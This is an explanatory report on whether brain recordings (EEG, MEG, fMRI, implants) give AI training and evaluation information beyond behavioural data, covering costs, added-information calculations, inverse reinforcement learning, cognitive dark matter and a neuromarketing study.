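# When brain recordings add information beyond behavioural data for training and evaluating AI

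## What are brain recordings and behavioural data, and how does AI use them?

AI systems learn about people mostly from behavioural data, which are records of what people do or say, such as the text they write, the labels they give to photographs, and the choices they make between two answers. Researchers can also train or test an AI model on brain recordings, which are measurements of brain activity from scalp sensors, scanners or implanted electrodes.

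Suppose a team wants a model to see objects roughly as people do. It can pay for an hour of brain scanning while one person looks at photographs, or spend the same money on crowdsourcing and get many hours of judgements of the same photographs from many online workers. Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* that an hour on a research scanner costs very roughly $1,000.

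*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes brain recordings and behavioural data collected using one image database. The researchers scanned three people's brains, recorded magnetic signals from the heads of four other people, and gathered 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 online workers. For each judgement, a worker saw three objects and picked the odd one out. In the scanner, a new photograph appeared every 4.5 seconds, so an hour could yield at most 800 responses from one person. Each response is a pattern across thousands of points in the brain, whereas each judgement is a single choice among three objects. The extra expense of scanning is justified only if the pattern contains something that the model needs and the judgements lack.

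### What the recording methods measure

Nerve cells signal electrically, and active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood. The common recording methods pick up one or other of these effects.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and a reference point such as the earlobe. The signal comes mainly from pyramidal neurons, which lie side by side in the cortex, so their small currents add up. According to *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026), a response large enough to show at the scalp combines the activity of millions of synapses. Skull and tissue then blur the signal. Many arrangements of sources would produce the same scalp voltages, so analysts have to add assumptions to choose among them. EEG is therefore poor at locating brain activity, though it is good at showing when the activity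 happened.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. Bone weakens these fields less than it weakens voltages, but the fields are tiny, and the standard sensors need deep cooling and a shielded room. *Brain decoding* (2023) gives MEG's spatial resolution as about a centimetre, while *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* gives it as millimetres.

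Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and produces a value for each. A whole-brain scan takes one to four seconds (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*). A person reads several words in that time. Faster scanners help only a little because the blood response peaks three to six seconds after the neural activity (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-computer interface*). Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) is portable and measures the same blood response by shining light through the scalp, but it reaches only the outer few centimetres of the head.

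Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull. Some lie on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography, or ECoG) and others reach deep into the brain. Both record local populations of around 500,000 neurons, while finer microelectrodes can pick out single cells. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of implanted recordings at about 100 times that of scalp EEG. Much of the remaining noise comes from the brain itself, because its response to the same picture varies each time. The main drawback is that implanting electrodes requires surgery. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* explains that most human recordings of this kind come from patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Doctors place the electrodes where they can help locate the source of the seizures.

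| Method | Spatial detail | Time resolution | Main noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Eye and body movement, electrical interference, blurring by the skull |
| MEG | Millimetres to about a centimetre | Milliseconds | Magnetic interference from the surroundings |
| fMRI | About a millimetre with the strongest common scanners | Seconds | Head motion, pulse, breathing, the scanner |
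| Implanted electrodes | Single neurons to several cubic millimetres | Milliseconds | The brain's own variability |

These differences affect what a model can learn. Banville and colleagues pooled eight public datasets, with 498 hours of recordings from 84 volunteers, and trained models to recover the photograph a person was looking at. With training sets of similar size, the more precise devices tended to give better results. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. The gain came from recording the same person for longer, while adding more people helped little. Crowdsourcing is better suited to covering many people, since a thousand workers can each contribute a few judgements to one dataset.

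### Labels, comparisons and text

A label assigns an item to a category. The best-known collection of labels is ImageNet, whose most used version has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), its makers took nouns from WordNet, a hand-made database of English, typed them into image search engines, and paid online workers to check the results. Ninety of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog. A model trained on these labels learns categories that came from human thought, but they are hardly the ones an ordinary person uses when looking around a room.

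In a preference comparison, a person chooses the better of two outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard use of such data, developers fit a reward model to many of these choices and then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison records which output the person preferred, but not why. Developers don't have to ask people to produce written text, because people have already written it for their own purposes. A language model learns from this text by repeatedly predicting the next word.

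Labels, comparisons and finished texts record the result of a mental process. Other behavioural data, which this report calls process data, give evidence of how a person reached that result, such as how long they hesitated, where they looked and what they said while thinking aloud. Process data matter for the comparison with brain recordings because a recording that is more useful than a label alone may still be less useful than a label with a response time.

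More behavioural data does not always help either. When Hebart and colleagues increased their dataset from 1.46 million odd-one-out judgements to 4.70 million, their model's accuracy on unseen choices stayed at about 64%. The larger dataset did improve finer predictions, such as how similar two animals look, in seven of eight tests. Even so, the researchers concluded that collecting more judgements of this kind might not justify the cost. So a team that already has millions of judgements gives up less by spending its next thousand dollars on brain scanning than a team that has none.

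### Recordings as a training signal

An encoding model predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or does, while a decoder predicts a stimulus, an intention or a state of mind from brain activity. To build either one, researchers commonly represent the stimulus as a list of numbers and fit a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Banville and colleagues, for example, trained decoders to predict, from a brain recording, the 1,536 numbers that an existing vision model uses to represent the photograph the person saw. An image generator can turn such predictions back into a picture.

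Recordings can enter training directly, through the loss. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and normally it measures errors on a task. Researchers can add a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × brain loss

The brain loss measures the gap between the recorded brain activity and the activity that an encoding model predicts from the AI model's internal state for the same stimulus. Reducing this loss moves the model's internal activity closer to the brain's. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss affects training, and at zero the recordings have no effect. A looser version compares patterns of similarity. If two photographs evoke similar activity in the brain, the loss penalises the model for representing them very differently. This version doesn't require matching artificial units to voxels. Brain-tuning means further training an existing model so that it predicts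 brain recordings better. For instance, researchers have brain-tuned speech models using fMRI of people listening to stories, and have reported some gains on language tasks.

The other way in is a decoded label. Here a decoder first turns the recording into a judgement, and the AI system then learns from the judgement as it would from a button press. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the error-related potential, a voltage change that appears within about half a second when a person notices a mistake. Their decoder reads a stretch of EEG and outputs p, the probability that the observer saw an error. The learning system, a simulated robot arm that has to move an object past obstacles, receives the reward

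total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The EEG term lowers the arm's reward for an action that probably looked wrong and raises it for one that probably looked right, while an uncertain reading near 0.5 has almost no effect. The arm succeeded in 37% of attempts on average with α at 0.3 and 14% with α at 0.5, compared with 22% without the EEG term. The spread around each average was larger than the differences between them. The EEG came from an older public dataset of twelve people who had watched a robot, so nobody was watching this arm while it learned. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) extends the method to blood-flow signals and uses them to adjust both the reward and the robot's estimates of how good an action is.

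A person who notices a robot's mistake could report it by pressing a key. Decoding that label from their brain activity adds something only where pressing the key would be too slow, too tiring or impossible, or where the brain signal is more graded than the key press.

### Recordings as a test

Researchers can also use recordings to evaluate a model that was not trained on them. The usual measure is neural predictivity, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) calls the brain score. Researchers show the same stimuli to people and to the model, then use part of the data to fit a linear mapping from the model's internal activity to the response at each voxel or electrode. They use this mapping to predict the remaining recordings and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. A high score means that the model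 contains the information needed to predict the brain's response in a form that a linear mapping can extract.

No model can score a perfect 1, because the recordings contain noise that no stimulus explains. The noise ceiling is the highest score that any model could reach given that noise. Researchers estimate it by showing the same stimuli several times and checking how well the responses agree. If the true response to each stimulus stays the same and only the noise changes, then for an average over n showings

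noise ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

where S is the variance of the true response across stimuli and N is the variance of the noise. Take a voxel with as much noise as signal. On a single showing its ceiling is 0.71, and a model that correlates at 0.5 with the recording has reached about 70% of what is possible. After twelve showings the ceiling rises to 0.96, and the same 0.5 looks a good deal worse. Reports therefore divide the raw score by the ceiling before they compare models across datasets.

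Dividing a model's score by the ceiling gives an accurate result only if the ceiling is estimated accurately. If the estimate is too low, the model looks closer to the brain than it is. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for four common estimators and found that existing methods put the ceiling too low in various settings. One method treats all variation between repetitions as noise. When the repetitions come from different people, some of that variation is a real difference between brains, and the method wrongly subtracts it.

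Behavioural data have noise ceilings as well. In the odd-one-out task, workers disagree often enough that a model treating them as interchangeable can predict at most about 68% of choices, compared with 33% by guessing. Hebart and colleagues found a ceiling of about 86% when the same worker saw the same three objects again, though this is probably an overestimate because the repeat came soon after the original. Much of the apparent noise in crowdsourced data therefore comes from differences between people, and a team could capture some of it without brain recordings by modelling each person separately.

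### How the idea developed

The first experiments were small, and Mineault and colleagues cite a very early one by Alona Fyshe and colleagues, who combined text with fMRI or MEG to represent the meanings of 60 words. The results matched human behaviour better than text-based representations did. In *WBE and DRL*, the essayist Gwern (2018) collected a number of such experiments, argued that they belonged together, and credited the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0. The title refers to whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer, and to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Gwern proposed a middle course between copying a brain and learning from scratch, with recordings as "side data" that guide ordinary training. One suggestion was to show a set of images to many people and train a network to match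 each person's brain activity in turn, in the hope that it would learn what their brains have in common. He cautioned that the methods were not necessarily the best on any task, and he suspected that a simpler approach with far more ordinary data would usually do as well.

By 2021, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, were discussing brain-computer interfaces as a source of data. They hoped to collect more data from each hour of a person's time, and to get data that would train a model to reason as people do rather than only produce the same sentences. For example, a reader's brain activity might give a richer signal of approval than a yes or no. Participants in the discussion also raised the good objection that a rating from one to ten might work equally well, and noted that someone would first have to find out which brain signals indicate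 approval, presumably by asking people.

Mineault and colleagues argue that before anyone collects neural data on a large scale, someone must find a niche in which it adds value over behavioural data. They foresee two ways this could happen: either behaviour cannot reveal the information of interest, or recordings deliver more bits per dollar. To deliver more bits per dollar, a recording method would have to match behaviour both in how much information it carries and in its marginal cost, which is the cost of one more hour once the equipment is in place. They call this "a high bar", since crowdsourcing makes behaviour easy to collect in quantity and behaviour can be less noisy than neural data. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (2026) has since made part of this comparison measurable by calculating how many extra task samples would improve a model as much as a given number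 of brain samples.

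## Can a brain recording hold information that behaviour lacks?

A person's answers, ratings and written text all come from activity in their brain, so a complete recording of that activity would contain at least as much information about the person as their behaviour does. Nobody has made such a recording. Whether a real, incomplete recording contains at least as much depends on what the researchers want to know and on what the recording misses.

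### From brain activity to behaviour

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time, A(t) for their observable actions, and B*(t) for the part of the activity that a scanner or electrode records. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so he treats A as a projection of B. He hypothesises that B* contains parts of B that are missing from A. Donoso works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, so he has a professional interest in whether this is true.

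Donoso's example is a person choosing the next word of a sentence. The action is only the word, but signals from brain regions involved in valuation and control might also show how confident the person was and which alternatives they were weighing. He concedes that using expensive recordings just to reconstruct the words would make little sense, since people already write those down.

The tempting argument goes like this:

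1. A mental state affects behaviour only through brain activity.
2. So complete knowledge of the brain activity would tell at least as much about the mental state as the behaviour does.
3. A recording measures brain activity, so it also tells at least as much as the behaviour does.

The second step follows from the first, but the third doesn't follow from either. A recording and an action each preserve only part of the information in the same brain activity, and they lose different parts. For example, a scalp electrode may record the same voltage for two words that the speaker pronounces differently. The second step also assumes that the brain activity covers the same period as the behaviour. In practice, an hour of scanner data is compared with everything a person has written or chosen over many years.

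Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) make a related case in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, named for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. In their scheme, brain activity (X) produces both the text and other data on which developers usually train AI (Y) and other behaviour, such as eye movements (Z). Researchers can infer X from Y using a theory of how people think, add Z, or measure X in the brain. They point out that Z helps only if it contains information that Y lacks. The same condition applies to brain recordings, because a scanner gives a blurred and noisy version of X.

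### Added information

Information theory makes this condition precise. The entropy of a target, written H(target), is the uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces that uncertainty:

I(target; behaviour) = H(target) − H(target | behaviour)

The vertical bar means "given". The data-processing inequality says that processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for any function applied to the data, and it holds for noisy processing too. If the target influences behaviour only through brain activity, then

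I(target; behaviour) ≤ I(target; complete brain activity)

*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) expresses the same principle in terms of errors. An ideal classifier never has a lower error rate on a processed signal than on the original. A recording is also a processed version of the complete activity, so the inequality puts the same upper limit on recordings as on behaviour. It doesn't determine which of the two is more informative.

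A team that already has behavioural data needs to know what the recording would add to it. This is the added information:

I(target; recording | behaviour) = H(target | behaviour) − H(target | behaviour and recording)

The information that a brain recording adds to behavioural data is never negative, and it never exceeds the uncertainty that the behaviour leaves. If people's answers leave no uncertainty, a recording adds zero bits, even if the scanner is perfect.

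### A rater and a decoder

Suppose the target is a yes/no fact and both answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. A human rater is right 90% of the time. A decoder working from someone's brain recording is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the rater's. Alone, the rater provides 0.53 bits and the decoder 0.12 bits.

After one rater has answered, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The decoder then removes about 0.04 bits of it, while a second rater with independent errors removes about 0.21. The decoder would have removed 0.12 bits before any rater answered, but much of its information is already in the first rater's answer. Its contribution keeps falling with more independent raters, to about 0.03 bits after two and 0.01 after three.

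Now suppose that all raters make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same feature misleads them. Further raters then repeat the first one's answer and add no information, however many there are. The decoder still adds 0.04 bits, provided that the misleading feature doesn't affect it too.

| Added after the first rater | Raters err independently | Raters share their errors |
|---|---|---|
| A second rater | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |
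| The decoder | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits |

Brain recordings matter most when people all make the same errors, because hiring more raters can't average those errors out. For instance, people might all be unaware of their reason for a choice, or all have a motive to hide it.

A single reading from this decoder still wouldn't change the best guess. If the rater answers yes, the probability of yes is 90%. It rises to 95% if the decoder also reads yes and falls to 79% if it reads no. Pushing the probability below half would take three independent readings, all of them no. Added information can therefore make a model's confidence more accurate without correcting any of its answers. Its effect on model error needs a separate calculation, like the one in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*

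The decoder's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much information it adds. Suppose researchers had trained it on the rater's answers instead of the truth, and it matched those answers 75% of the time and differed at random otherwise. It would still be right about the target 70% of the time and provide 0.12 bits on its own. But it would add no information to the rater's answer, because its output would depend on the target only through that answer. A team that trains a decoder on crowdsourced labels, hoping it will correct those labels, may have this problem.

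Conversely, a recording that carries no information about the target by itself can add information when combined with the rater's answers. Suppose the rater knows the answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so that 90% of the answers are again correct. Adding a recording that showed only when the rater was guessing would raise the total from 0.53 bits to 0.80. That gain of 0.27 bits is more than a second rater provides. Donoso suggests a use of this kind, in which developers use a brain signal of confidence to give more weight to the ratings that people were sure of. The rater's response time might reveal a guess just as well, and much more cheaply.

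### Different minds, same behaviour

Behaviour was unreliable in the example, but even perfectly reliable behaviour can leave a question unanswered, because different inner processes can produce identical behaviour. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Two explanations fit all possible data of a given kind equally well, so collecting more of that data can't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a hand of poker to show that opposite goals can produce the same behaviour. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and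 have judged from his manner that he holds the tens.

The paper turns this into a general result about inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. It describes a person by a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. An explanation fits the behaviour if

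p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy π, so further watching would add nothing. They then show that every reward function R fits this policy, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs π. Using an earlier theorem, the paper also shows that whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the system loses at least half of the most it could possibly lose.

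An obvious reply is that these explanations are contrived, and that the observer should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. On this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
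- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain. A sensible explanation needs much more detail. Experiments have found, for example, that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to state the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. The researchers argue that the sensible explanation is therefore longer than the absurd ones, though they offer this as a conjecture. They do show that simplicity can't distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. All this holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

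The paper concludes that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting rationally. A commenter on Armstrong's online post about the result objected that plenty of natural assumptions are available, for example that somebody who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich presumably didn't want to stab themselves. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious assumptions exclude many explanations, but he thought far too many would remain. He also said he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not abandon it.

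The reader's objection seems right but incomplete. The theorem shows that inferring people's wishes from behaviour requires assumptions, and people do this tolerably well every day with assumptions that they share. How much must be assumed remains unsettled. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a potentially powerful assumption that human values have a rational structure, so an AI system can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour.

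### Would a recording settle what someone wants?

Alice's two possible motives lead to the same action by different steps. If she wants money, she works out her chances of winning from the cards, but if she wants Bob, she works them out from his manner and calls because she expects to lose. An observer who could see these steps could tell which motive she had. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, provided the observer knows what the inner variables stand for. A variable in a computer program might be called "probability of winning", but brain activity has no such labels.

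The observer in Armstrong's post knows both a person's behaviour and their "internal brain wiring" and still can't identify their preferences, but uses the wiring only to predict what the person will do. If an explanation must also match the steps inside the brain, many of the absurd ones fail. For example, a planner that ignores all rewards fits badly with a brain that visibly compares options before choosing.

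Even with a brain recording, researchers would struggle to rule out that a person wants the opposite of what they choose. Suppose a signal in someone's brain gets stronger whenever they look at the option they are about to choose. Researchers fit a decoder to the person's choices and call its output "value". If the person wanted the opposite and always chose wrongly, the researchers would have recorded the same signal, fitted the same decoder and still called its output "value". That label therefore depends on their assumption that people tend to choose what they want.

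This may still be progress. Researchers could train the decoder in situations where almost everyone agrees about what a person wants, such as when a thirsty person is offered water, and then use it where the behaviour is ambiguous. The claim that thirsty people want water is easier to defend than the claim that people are rational in general. But the method also assumes that the signal means the same thing in the new situation. Donoso acknowledges a similar difficulty in inferring a mental process from activity in a particular brain region, but he thinks the approach remains valid and that researchers can improve its accuracy.

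Another option is to get the meaning of the signal from a theory of how the brain learns. In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues suggest that combining behaviour with brain data "could help alleviate" the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Some neurons that release dopamine appear to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that an animal gets and the reward that it expected. In the standard model of this kind of learning, the reward can be recovered by rearranging an equation:

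reward = prediction error + V(now) − γ × V(next)

Here V is the total future reward that the animal expects from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A researcher who could measure the prediction error and estimate V could calculate the reward without assuming that the animal chooses well. The roadmap cautions that these neurons don't all signal the same thing, and their signals depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. The reward system may also respond to things that a person doesn't want on reflection. A smoker who is trying to quit may show a strong reward signal at the sight of a cigarette, and a researcher would need a normative assumption to say whether that signal or the decision to quit should count as the smoker's preference.

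Recordings also have an identifiability problem. The roadmap cites a study of people listening to English podcasts, which used one language model trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English. The two models predicted the listeners' brain responses equally well, so the recordings couldn't show which task, if either, resembles what the brain does. A recording can exclude some explanations that behaviour leaves open, but choosing among the rest still requires assumptions, and a decoder can make those assumptions easy to overlook.

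### Information that a learner can use

The calculations so far treat all information present in the data as available, but a learner with limited data and computing power may be unable to extract it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could break the code, but the message is useless to anyone without that computing power.

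"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" defines usable information relative to a predictive family, which is the set of models the learner can use. Usable information is how much, in bits, an observation improves the best prediction that any model in the set can make. If the set contains every possible model, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. For example, decoding a message adds no information in the standard sense, but it can greatly increase the usable information.

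Usable information helps explain why a cheap button press can be more useful than an expensive scan. When a person presses a button, their brain has already reduced a large amount of activity to one clear answer. This discards information, but what is left is very easy to use. A scan of the same person may retain more information about the target, but that information is spread across thousands of noisy voxels in a pattern that differs from one brain to the next. Similarly, the 0.12 bits in the example are only what the 70% decoder extracted, and the recording itself may contain more.

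Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a related result for a classifier that sorts items into two classes and approaches the ideal classifier as its training data grow. For any finite number of training samples, some form of processing before classification improves its accuracy. The inequality still holds for the ideal classifier, but nobody has enough data to train it. Removing noise from a recording, or reducing it to a few well-chosen features, can therefore help a decoder even though neither step can add information.

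Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is difficult to estimate from signals with thousands of dimensions. Xu and colleagues show that the error in an estimate of usable information has an upper limit. This limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. A richer set of models can detect subtler patterns but needs more data to avoid fitting noise.

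A team can measure added information in the same way, by training one model to predict the target from behaviour alone and another to predict it from behaviour and recordings together. The difference between their prediction errors on new examples, measured in bits, estimates how much usable information the recordings add. In theory this can't be negative, because the second model could ignore the recordings, but the estimate can often fall below zero in practice because a model trained on too few recordings learns their noise and predicts worse than it would without them. If a team finds no gain after a few hours of scanning, it has learned that its decoder couldn't use those recordings. It would need to try more data and better decoders before concluding that the information is absent.

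## What can behaviour not reveal?

Brain recordings can only remove uncertainty that behaviour leaves, so the most promising targets are those that people's actions reveal little about. In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues list four kinds of target for which brain recordings might provide training data that is hard to get otherwise. They suggest that elaborate behavioural data designed by cognitive scientists could serve the same purpose, so the list shows where ordinary labels fall short but does not establish that brain recordings are necessary.

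### Four kinds of hidden target

Some targets are hard to label, such as moral judgements, complex emotions and long-term decisions. An online worker can tell in a second whether a photograph contains a dog, but may have no clear answer when asked whether a doctor should lie to a frightened patient. The question format may be at fault, since a worker who is 60% sure can't express that with a yes or no but could with a slider. If the worker hasn't made up their mind, the brain contains no finished judgement for a scanner to detect. Long-term decisions are hard to label for a different reason: nobody knows whether a career choice was good until years later, and a recording made on the day of the choice doesn't contain the outcome either.

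People also have skills they can't explain, such as avoiding accidents while driving or sensing the mood of a conversation. A driver may brake before a child runs into the road and be unable to say what warned them. A camera and a pedal sensor can still record the braking, so a model can learn from thousands of such demonstrations without anybody explaining them. But the demonstrations don't record what the driver noticed and rightly ignored, so a model trained only to copy behaviour may learn a shortcut that works in familiar conditions and fails badly in new ones. People's judgments can partly remedy this with little effort, since people find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. A driving instructor who couldn't write down the rules for safe overtaking can still watch two attempts and pick the safer one.

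Sometimes a team wants a model to learn how a person reached a decision, such as the steps of a plan. Developers already reward models for good intermediate steps as well as good answers, a method called process supervision. People can write out their steps, but this is tedious and expensive, and Mineault and colleagues propose brain recordings as another source. A written solution omits steps the writer took too quickly to notice. A recording may omit them too, because a chess player can consider and reject a move in the time an fMRI scanner takes to image the whole brain once.

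Finally, a person's inner state may not match their behaviour. The roadmap's examples include motivation, malice, duplicity and sycophancy. Suppose that workers who rate a chatbot's answers praise the ones they think the company wants praised. Adding more workers with the same motive won't average out the error, because they all share it. The case for brain recordings is therefore strongest for hidden states like these, but a decoder for them is also the hardest to check, because nobody has a reliable list of what people conceal.

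Some advocates go much further and claim that the text and images people produce represent only a tiny fraction of their intentions, thoughts and values. This claim appears in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the notes from a two-hour workshop where 16 specialists suggested and ranked ideas. The notes offer no evidence for it.

### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* turns the idea into a general explanation of why AI is "jagged", meaning very good at some difficult tasks and oddly poor at some easy ones. Its name refers to brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour, and Mineault and colleagues list six abilities of this kind that they think current models lack or have only in part:

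- metacognition, which means judging what one knows and noticing when a plan is failing;
- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the rules change;
- lifelong learning, which adds new skills without erasing old ones;
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation;
- social and common-sense reasoning about people and objects;
- emotional intelligence, including the recognition of feelings in oneself and others.

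According to the paper, these abilities leave few traces because people monitor their own thinking in private, a flash of insight comes only once, and much social reasoning happens in conversations that nobody puts online. These are reasons to expect the abilities to be rare in existing data, and the paper also uses "dark matter" to mean abilities under-represented in standard training data. But an ability that is rare in existing data isn't necessarily hidden from behavioural measurement. If a behaviour is rare on the internet, a developer can pay people to produce more of it. A brain recording adds information of its own only if careful measurement of behaviour would still miss the ability.

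As an illustration, the researchers asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to write a web page for practising chess positions with checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with movable pieces, but none completed the task reliably, most often because the positions were invalid. In one position, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. When the researchers gave Claude Code, a coding system, repeated feedback, it kept using the failing approach. They interpret this as a failure of metacognition and flexibility, though they expect newer models to fix this particular fault.

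Their broader evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, counted in human working time. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute, its success rate would fall exponentially with the length of the task. Write t80 for the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time and t50 for the length at which it succeeds half the time. Then

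t80 / t50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Mineault and colleagues divide the task length at which success is 80% by the length at which it is 50% (t50). This ratio is about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards, and 0.04 for people. A recent model therefore falls from 80% to 50% success when tasks get about five times longer, while people fall that far only when tasks get 25 times longer. Since GPT-4, t50 has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio has not changed. The researchers conclude that models now make fewer mistakes per step but have not become better at recovering from them.

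The human figure is unreliable because it comes from only two points, a success rate of 50% at about 90 minutes and 20% at 16 hours. The researchers fitted a curve with two free parameters, which could pass through both points even if its shape was wrong. Even a well-established gap between people and models would show only that people do something models don't, not that developers need brain recordings to teach it.

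Progress in 2026 is a more direct test. Mineault and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI benchmarks as evidence that models lack flexibility, since people quickly work out unfamiliar rules and models struggle to. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, places the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published in the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard test software. Mineault and colleagues say that large brain datasets suitable for teaching such abilities do not exist, so this gain can hardly have come from them.

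AI can thus learn an ability from its results even when the ability is hard to see in behaviour. A game has a score, so developers can reward success and let training find some process that achieves it, whether or not people use the same one. The argument for recordings is therefore weaker where someone can check the answer, and stronger for social and emotional abilities, where often nobody can. It also still applies to the researchers' narrower aim of building systems whose failures people can anticipate. They acknowledge that ordinary AI research may remove the jaggedness before neuroscience has much effect, but say the data would still help to explain human thought.

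The paper's most useful finding for anyone planning a study is its survey of 21 large brain datasets, most of them from projects that scan a few people for many hours. The researchers sorted the datasets' tasks into three tiers by how well AI performs them. The top tier includes vision, language comprehension and face recognition, and the bottom tier includes flexibility, empathy and reasoning about other minds. The datasets concentrate heavily on vision and language. Many other neuroscience studies cover the lower tiers, but they are typically small, short and designed to test a single hypothesis.

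Mineault and colleagues see an opportunity in the overlap between the abilities neuroscientists record at scale and those AI does well. The overlap is weak evidence that recording an ability would help AI master it. Pictures and sentences are easy to present in a scanner and abundant on the internet, which could explain why neuroscientists record responses to them and why AI handles them well. But if experiments with existing recordings show little benefit, one reason may be that the recordings cover abilities for which behavioural data were already plentiful. The researchers propose collecting about 500 hours of well-labelled recordings of the neglected abilities as a first milestone. At Banville and colleagues' estimate of $1,000 an hour, the scanner time would cost roughly $500,000.

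### Forecasting what other people will choose

Mineault and colleagues claim that behaviour sometimes can't supply the information of interest, and they cite a 2010 review of neuromarketing, the use of brain recordings to study customers, by Dan Ariely and Gregory Berns. Marketing is a good place to test the claim because sales eventually show which forecast was right.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to help pay for documentary films. The 36 films were real projects on Kickstarter, a website where a project goes ahead only if it raises its target amount before a deadline. For each film, participants saw a picture from the project's page for two seconds and a description for six, then pressed yes or no. They had $5 to spend, and one decision, picked at random, counted for real. After the scan, they rated how much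 they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it had made them feel. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 had reached their targets.

The researchers then trained models to predict two different things, each with a 50% chance of being right by guessing:

| Target | Ratings and choices | Selected brain regions | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scanned person's own choice | 86.4% (ratings only) | 57.8% | 58.7% |
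| Whether the project reached its target online | 52.9% | 59.1% | 67% |

People's ratings predicted their own choices far better than brain scans did, and adding brain data to the ratings didn't improve the prediction. This comparison may overstate how well ratings predict choices, because people gave them after they had chosen. Brain activity predicted the online outcome better than chance, but ratings and choices did not. The predictive activity was in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that the researchers associate with positive anticipation. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which they associate with weighing several considerations together, predicted the scanned person's choice but not the online outcome.

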